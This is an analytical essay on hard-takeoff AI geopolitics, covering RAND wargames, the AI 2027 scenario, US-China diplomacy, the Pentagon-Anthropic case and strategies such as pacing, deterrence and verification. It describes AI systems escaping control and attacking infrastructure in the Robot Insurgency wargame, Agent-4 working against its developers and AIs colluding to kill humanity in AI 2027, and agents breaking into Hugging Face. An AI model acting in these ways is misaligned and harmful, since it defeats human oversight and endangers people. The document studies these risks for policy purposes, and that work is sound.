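Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times, resembles the start of a hard takeoff. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about eleven times what Alibaba actually plans to invest per year. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

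Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep an advantage. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

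Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's AI or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Neither group could check the claims they were given, so they had to guess whether China's schedule was realistic, whether the company really had AGI, and how long they had to act. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and especially to judge whether a lead would last. But players who expect a decisive first-mover advantage feel the most pressure to act before anyone has made that assessment.

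RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. It begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread, which would be hard to get while they were also countering China.

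A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories. All four groups thought cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and saw the value of a private channel to Beijing that predated the emergency. They had also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive, preventive action. A government that saw signs of a rival's takeoff but couldn't tell how far it had gone might feel the same pressure.

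In the RAND exercises, all the players are on the American side and China's actions are scripted. Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, instead lets government leaders and company executives react to one another. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies in the game generally race one another, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is weak evidence against Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is more likely to attack than the follower, because players who order a missile strike don't face real retaliation.

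Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, also co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that governments start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

### Longer stories

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, follows a takeoff from beginning to end. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems that do more and more of its research. China combines its best researchers in one national project, and early in 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By autumn, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 50 times as fast, and China is two months behind. Then researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4,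 is working against them, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

Research at 50 times the ordinary speed makes more than eight years of progress in two months, so the committee has a lot to lose by stopping. In one ending it continues, and the American and Chinese systems eventually make a deal and kill humanity. In the other, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which preserves the lead while the company builds a system it can trust. Humanity survives, but a very small group of people holds enormous power.

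The story assumes that one company is far ahead of the other American developers. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) points out that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If the second American company were only a few weeks behind the first, a committee that stopped the leader would barely slow the country. The government would have to stop all the leading companies at once, probably with less evidence of danger from the others.

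RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* looks further ahead, with eight scenarios for the world that AGI might eventually produce. They explore whether development is centralised or spread among many actors, and whether the result is good or bad for the United States. geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them:

- In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States, and everyone else trails behind.
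- In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.
- In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction.

The first is roughly what advocates of racing hope a hard takeoff would bring. The third needs a disaster bad enough to frighten every government but small enough that they could still respond. A slow takeoff would allow more time for such a warning.

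### How much can a game show?

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and there were too few runs to support much prediction. Even if players had reacted the same way in all six runs of Two Moonshots, the true chance of that reaction in a similar group could be as low as 61%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The players also held their own beliefs before the exercises began. People who distrust China may be more likely both to expect a lasting first-mover advantage and to favour aggressive measures, in which case expecting a lasting advantage might not cause the aggression. RAND could test this by telling a random half of the groups that experts expect any lead to last, and the other half that experts expect it to fade.

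Wargames generally have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, according to War on the Rocks, and they give players a strong bias towards action. People who have set aside two hours to manage a crisis want to act, while a real president can put off a decision for weeks. Many players have also never held the jobs they are acting out. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials.

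Exercises are useful for finding gaps in government planning. If experienced officials can't say who would check a company's claim to have built AGI, the government probably has a problem, even if the participants are unrepresentative.

### What the United States has done

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is based on the premise that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of its proposals would suit any important industry. They include lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and better enforcement of chip controls. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will win, a view closer to Ding's ideas about diffusion than to a sprint for superintelligence.

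On September 29, 2026, President Trump adopted a term from takeoff scenarios when he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same day, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The new name makes American policy harder to interpret, because an official who talks about superintelligence may now mean either a system far beyond human ability or ordinary software, such as a program that sorts satellite photographs.

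Trump has sent mixed signals. In September he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). By November he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) presents this remark alongside recent Chinese statements.

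Trump's chip policy is also mixed. The administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, lists this decision among the main disputes over American strategy. But the tighter rules of November 16 also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

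Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But the US government also lets China buy good AI chips in return for a share of the revenue, which it probably wouldn't do if it were sure that a few months' lead would decide the future. American policy looks more like an attempt to stay ahead while making money than like preparation for a hard takeoff.

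### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In Two Moonshots, the company asks the government for help. The real dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began when Anthropic tried to limit the government's use of its technology. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

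The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

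That argument could apply to any company that keeps updating a model after the government buys it. It gives the state a strong claim to control AI its armed forces depend on. But the designation is a way of refusing to do business with a company, and doesn't make it hand over a model or change its terms. Such a penalty works best against a supplier the government can replace. In a hard takeoff, one company might have a system that no competitor could match, and the government would need that company more than the company needed defence contracts.

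The government would then have to use harsher powers, such as ordering the company to supply the model or taking the company over. Either would probably lead to another court case. The existing case has already lasted months, long enough for much of a hard takeoff to happen. So far, the US government has shown that it can punish a leading AI company, but not that it can direct one quickly.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

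In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) sets out a common American argument about China and then puts it to a dozen experts. The argument is that America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. It depends on the claim that China won't slow down, which many of the people who repeat the argument admit they aren't qualified to judge.

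The case that China isn't racing relies mainly on its official emphasis on adoption and its lack of a centralised AGI project. The chip trade adds some new evidence. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. A government trying to reach AGI within 12 months, as in RAND's scenario, would presumably buy every good chip on sale. China seems to have put self-sufficiency ahead of speed, although Bessent has an interest in saying chip sales to China do little harm.

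China's companies sound more ambitious. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She saw an "implementable and actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

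If that is right, they may expect self-improvement to make products cheaper and better, but not to far exceed human ability. Companies in China, like those elsewhere, also have reason to impress investors. Their plans are still relevant to a takeoff, because recursive self-improvement could begin in a company that was only trying to cut its research costs.

Senior Chinese officials have begun to discuss extreme risks from AI but have rejected calls to slow down (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). In September, after a week of alarming statements from Silicon Valley, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including threats to the security of China's political regime. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering"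 and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart (The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026).

On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned, according to jacquesthibs, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, is less definite than the English, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article doesn't call for slower development, and others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

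The article is good evidence that the idea of a runaway takeoff has reached the Party's own publications. It is much weaker evidence about what China will do. A leader who comes to believe in an intelligence explosion might support a treaty, or might decide that China has to reach one first. Chinese scientists have argued for caution in semi-official settings. For example, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). Seven months later, the Chinese government rejected American calls to slow down.

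China's government does not seem to be racing to build superintelligence, but it doesn't seem willing to slow down for Washington's sake either. Thompson's reasoning conflates whether China is racing with whether it would slow down. If China isn't racing, the United States has more time than its politicians often assume, though that time is still limited if China won't slow down.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

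Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI became more prominent each time. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026).

In September, Xi made a three-day visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Hours earlier, Mills had described a weaker agreement to continue an AI dialogue and only to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

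The third meeting took place on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence, but Trump said they didn't go into how to define it. The next day he announced that the two countries would develop "joint guardrails". Bessent gave the most specific account, saying both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

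Bessent described the agreement inconsistently, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of not letting AI be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone that picks its own target or a missile defence system that has seconds to fire, while the second might cover only decisions such as starting an invasion, which no government wants to leave to a machine anyway. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but much less clear, and neither government had explained how it would work by late November, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

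The rule would also be hard to verify. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests is involved in the decision, at least on paper, and an army could remove that step by changing its software. If both sides kept to the rule, it might make a "flash war" between automated systems less likely. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not slow a takeoff inside a company's data centres.

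The September channel could matter more in a takeoff. It is close to what the players in Robot Insurgency wanted, a quick way to ask Beijing whether an attack was deliberate or the work of an escaped AI system. Its value would depend on who answers, what counts as an incident, and whether either government would admit to losing control of its AI. Competition has continued, with the United States tightening its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the contest for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

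## Which strategies have been proposed, and what does each assume?

Trump and Xi have agreed on a hotline and some loose principles for military AI, but neither government has published a plan for a hard takeoff. Researchers have proposed several plans, and they disagree mostly because they have different beliefs about how fast a takeoff would be, whether a lead would become decisive, whether anyone could watch or stop a rival, and whether people could control the result.

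RAND published the broadest comparison in September 2026, as *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its seven archetypal strategies:

- Dominance: the United States leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programmes.
- Co-Development: the United States leads a consortium, including China, that pools computing power and builds safe superintelligence under shared governance.
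- Preparedness: companies and governments coordinate informally, through voluntary commitments, phased deployment and incident reports, and the country gets better at recovering from AI incidents.
- Moratorium: all countries stop AI development above set thresholds, and can verify that the others have stopped.
- Deterrence: the United States stops its own frontier development above set thresholds, then prevents foreign programmes from crossing them and destroys them if necessary.
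- Continuity of Society: after everything else has failed, hardened and self-sustaining settlements keep some people alive and in charge of their own lives.
- Acceleration: markets, competition and rapid trial and error make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful.

RAND puts the first three strategies in a family called "coexistence", meaning that people live alongside advanced AI. The family can therefore include both Dominance and a consortium with China.

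The choice among the seven depends on five uncertainties:

1. How close is AI to being so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits?
2. Can people and advanced AI reach a stable coexistence?
3. Can governments cooperate to restrain development?
4. Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage?
5. Can technology controls suppress AI programmes, at home or abroad?

If each of the five questions had a yes-or-no answer, there would be 32 possible worlds. Dominance suits worlds where people can live with superintelligence and one country can gain a decisive lead and hold the others back. Moratorium suits worlds where danger is close and governments can agree to restrain themselves. If they can't agree but one of them can suppress foreign programmes, Deterrence becomes possible. Under Deterrence, unlike the mutual-sabotage proposal MAIM, the United States would also stop its own frontier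 work.

Takeoff speed affects whether most of these strategies' assumptions hold. A faster takeoff brings danger closer, makes a decisive advantage more likely, and leaves less time to negotiate or suppress AI development. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for an American lead large enough to provide both a margin for error and the power to set up a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence. A very fast takeoff might provide that power but leave no time to make the system safe, while a slow one would provide the time, but rivals could refuse the regime.

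### Keeping the options open

Because nobody knows the answers to the five questions, RAND recommends a strategy it calls Freedom of Action: spending money now so that the United States can still choose later. Clark lists four lines of effort for the government: investing in AI safety and in tools that keep people in control; building the means to monitor frontier AI and verify agreements; overhauling its national security institutions; and helping citizens and companies prepare, including with "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

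RAND's researchers had been working towards this in two earlier papers. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six archetypes and several no-regret steps, which are worth taking whatever happens. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) then argued that human-AI coexistence and a stable security order depend on each other. Coexistence and a stable order became the first two lines of effort.

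Suppose a government has two strategies. Each has a payoff of 10 in the world that suits it and 0 in the other, and the two worlds are equally likely. Committing to one strategy now yields 5 on average. Keeping both options open reduces the payoff by 2, so the government gets 8 if it learns which world it is in before it has to choose, and 3 on average if it has to guess. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of learning in time is above 40%.

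A hard takeoff lowers that chance, and it also leaves too little time for some options. If a verification system takes two years to build, a government has that option only if somebody started two years earlier. Pursuing one option can also rule out another. If American companies develop AI at full speed while the US government keeps a moratorium in reserve, they may reach the dangerous level before the government decides, and show everyone else how to reach it.

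Clark, whose own company, Anthropic, builds one of the most capable AI systems, thinks current American policy is closest to Acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

### Riding out a rival's success

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to survive an AI shock, even if a rival reaches AGI first. This resembles riding out an attack in nuclear strategy, where a country's forces can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so its leaders don't have to launch on a warning alone. Frelinger and Mueller aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

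The strategy is to make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, and to quickly develop countermeasures to whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. An anonymous blogger's *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a review of the proposal, describes the resilience measures as hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for destabilising military uses of AI. A Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up the countermeasures, and the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate the work.

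Frelinger and Mueller's case rests largely on the number of assumptions behind a sprint to AGI. According to the review, they identify five: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, no rival takes drastic action to prevent them, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. Even if each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

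Rideout also makes a demanding assumption, that countermeasures can keep up with new threats. If the new agency needs four months to field each countermeasure and a rival develops one dangerous capability a year, the country faces an unanswered threat about a third of the time. If the rival develops one every two weeks, the country faces about eight unanswered threats at any moment. The reviewer raises this objection in general terms, warning that riding out the transition might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance" if the rival's AI keeps improving itself.

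Rideout can also fall back on nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that even a large technological lead wouldn't let a rival safely eliminate a nuclear deterrent, the United States could be far behind and still be safe from conquest, though it might lose many smaller disputes.

The reviewer also thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that a government can tell when a rival is about to reach AGI while relying on the new intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications early. But spotting applications is a different task, and often an easier one. A new drone leaves evidence in factories and test ranges that an improved model in a data centre does not, though a new cyberweapon may leave no evidence until somebody uses it. The reviewer's doubts about cost are harder to answer. Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but spare data centres and dispersed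 staff take money and engineers away from research.

In an essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", which adds diplomacy to a similar plan. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and might cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and prepare its society to keep functioning during disruptions. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. He worries most about a long series of separate attacks and accidents, which bombing Chinese data centres would not prevent. He admits that a single clear threshold could change leaders' minds, and a promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep.

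Resilience might even help a country win. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents whatever the precautions. If AI makes such accidents routine, success depends on AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents, and a country that loses the race to AGI could come out ahead later.

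Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year to each of two countries. The leader starts seven months earlier but loses 4 units a year to accidents and disruption, while the follower loses only 2. The follower's total gains overtake the leader's two years and four months after the leader starts. But if the benefits double every year and each country loses the same share as before, the follower never catches up, because the seven-month lead is then worth more than the leader's extra losses. Jackson's argument therefore depends on benefits arriving fairly steadily. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly assumes that AI will diffuse over a long period, and rejects the idea that the race has a clear end point.

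### From neither side having AGI to both

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) leaves open whether AGI will arrive and examines what the United States and China would face if it did. It names five ways AGI could shift power between them: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects that follow from the others. None of these is automatic, because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to turn the technology into power at all.

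CNAS divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have AGI.

The third phase lasts as long as the gap between the two countries, now about seven months. They would be roughly equal again at the start of the fourth phase if takeoff were slow, but could be further apart than ever if it were hard. CNAS also warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

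Much of CNAS's advice would be sensible in any phase, such as talking to both allies and China about AGI, tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and cushioning the effects on society. Two recommendations are more extreme. CNAS wants the government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

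These two recommendations rest on different assumptions. Intervention makes sense in the second phase if a Chinese monopoly would be intolerable and American spies could see it coming. Stealing the system makes sense in the third phase, but only if the United States could survive coming second and the stolen system would still be useful once it was running, which is doubtful in a very fast takeoff. Preparing for both is a reasonable hedge. The exercise is inexpensive, and if officials found no workable way to intervene, that would be important to know. However, China could mistake the exercise for a plan to intervene.

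### Amodei's plan to slow down

Unlike Rideout and most of CNAS's advice, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed changing the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

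His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do in some countries. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

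Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two now, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also thinks that democracies acting alone can delay AI development only by as much time as they lead China. With a seven-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 14 months before China, at full speed, caught up. That would delay their progress by seven months, less than the year or two Amodei wants.

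The result changes if much of China's progress comes from copying. If an American slowdown cut China's speed to 70%, American companies could go at half speed for 35 months and gain about a year and a half. Parrack is optimistic for another reason. He thinks America's ninefold advantage in computing power makes pacing feasible, and that pacing may reduce overall speed little or not at all.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model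 to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations. With a 14-day wait, a company could produce at most 26 generations a year, and a thousandfold gain would require each system to be only 1.3 times as capable as the last. With a 90-day wait, it could produce at most four, and each would have to be 5.6 times as capable. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would therefore hardly restrain a hard takeoff, but the 90-day legal version might prevent one. A waiting period also slows development least when the danger is lowest, since 14 days adds only about 8% to a six-month generation. However, developers could avoid the wait by making many small updates to an old model or giving it better tools, so the law would need a good definition of a new model.

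Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it helps Beijing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. Anthropic's own measures do have a cost, but it doesn't seem to have worried investors. According to Parekh, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement.

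Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI would turn into military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers. He adds that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but treats it as a controllable weapon when he discusses China. That criticism isn't quite fair, because Amodei also warns that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control. Bauschard's stronger argument is that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out.

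The plan also assumes the extra time will be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A seven-month delay would help little if alignment needs a scientific breakthrough that might take twenty years.

### A cartel, or everything in the open

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel". In an ordinary cartel, the main producers of a good agree to compete less with one another and to keep newcomers out. For the United States and China to do this with AI, each would have to believe the other was keeping to the limits, and together they would have to control what everyone else needs to develop AI.

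The second condition might hold for a while. According to Segal's figures, the two countries had about 90% of the computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025. If everyone else pooled the rest, they would have about 13% as much as the United States alone. With λ at 0.5, they would do research about 37% as fast as the United States did before the freeze. If they started from open-weight models four months behind the frozen frontier, they could reach it in about eleven months. For the cartel to last longer, it would also have to restrict chips and open models, and countries such as India and France would have good reason to object.

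*AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, takes almost the opposite approach. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Governments also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that anyone who breaks the deal can expect to lose their chips. Openness would remove much of the reason to spy and make it harder for anyone to build a secret lead. But if the deal collapsed, dozens of companies would start racing from almost the same place, all knowing the best methods.

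### What inspectors would have to find, and how fast

Arms-control specialists call the period between breaking an agreement and having the forbidden weapon "breakout time." The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that period at about a year. An agreement on AI would work only if the other side could detect cheating, agree on what it meant and respond before the breakout was complete.

Inspectors would have three main things to look for. The first is large undeclared data centres, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. The second is what the chips in declared data centres are doing, which is harder to establish because the same chips can switch within hours from serving ordinary customers to running thousands of automated AI researchers. A ban on large training runs alone would miss much of a software intelligence explosion. The third, and the hardest to find, is a better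 algorithm, which might fit on a memory stick and could make a small, hidden set of chips dangerous.

Suppose a country secretly diverts 5% of its computing power to a forbidden project. With λ at 0.5, the project does research at about 22% of full speed. If getting from the legal limit to a dangerous system would take two years at full speed, the secret project needs almost nine years, so inspectors have plenty of time. If it would take two months at full speed, the secret project needs only nine months. Inspectors who visited every month and had a 20% chance of finding the project each time would have an 87% chance of catching it before it finished, but only a 59% chance of catching it in the first four months, when there was still time for diplomacy.

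Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development. They could see things that satellites and power meters miss, but they could also learn a company's secrets. Even METR, an American organization that had Anthropic's cooperation, had to leave most of its strongest evidence out of its public report. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's inspectors that kind of access soon. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys the methods each country could use alone or with the other. Its closing scenario starts after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to frighten governments into action. In a hard takeoff, that warning might come too late for anyone to build the verification equipment.

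### How each strategy could fail

Takeoff speed, which the table covers, is separate from timelines and is only one reason to prefer one strategy to another. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperation, strategic advantage and a moratorium, and finds that cooperation works best when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking an advantage becomes more viable when timelines are short or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if cooperation looks unlikely.

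| Strategy | Key assumption | If takeoff is faster than expected | If takeoff is slower than expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | A lead becomes decisive and the leader controls its AI | The leader has no time to make its AI safe | Rivals copy the technology and catch up |
| Co-Development | Rivals can pool chips and trust inspections | Takeoff starts before the consortium exists | Members grow impatient and leave |
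| Preparedness | Incidents are survivable | The first big incident overwhelms the defences | Companies stop honouring voluntary commitments |
| Moratorium | Governments can find forbidden projects | A small hidden project is enough | Cheaper chips and political pressure wear the ban down |
| Deterrence | Governments can find and stop foreign programmes | The rival finishes before anyone strikes | No single step seems worth a war |
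| Continuity of Society | Settlements can survive hostile AI | Nobody has finished building them | They absorb money that prevention needed |
| Acceleration | Trial and error makes AI safe | The first serious error may be irreversible | Haste causes accidents for little strategic gain |
| Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium | Countermeasures keep up and no lead is decisive | Threats multiply faster than countermeasures | Spare capacity and hardening slow the economy |
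| Pacing | A modest delay makes AI much safer | The lead is too short to provide enough time | China overtakes companies that are still waiting |
| AI cartel | A few states control the chips and can detect cheating | One member cheats and wins before the others react | Outsiders build their own chips and models |

A government can combine some of these strategies. Better cyber defences and research on verification would be useful under nearly all of them, and don't require anyone to predict the speed of a takeoff. Other strategies conflict. The United States can't both publish all its research, as *AI 2040* proposes, and keep the secrets that Dominance needs. Export controls protect the lead that gives Amodei's strategy the time it needs, but they also give China less reason to join a consortium that pools its chips with America's. If Washington disperses and hardens its data centres for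 Rideout, it also removes the vulnerability that mutually assured compute destruction would depend on.
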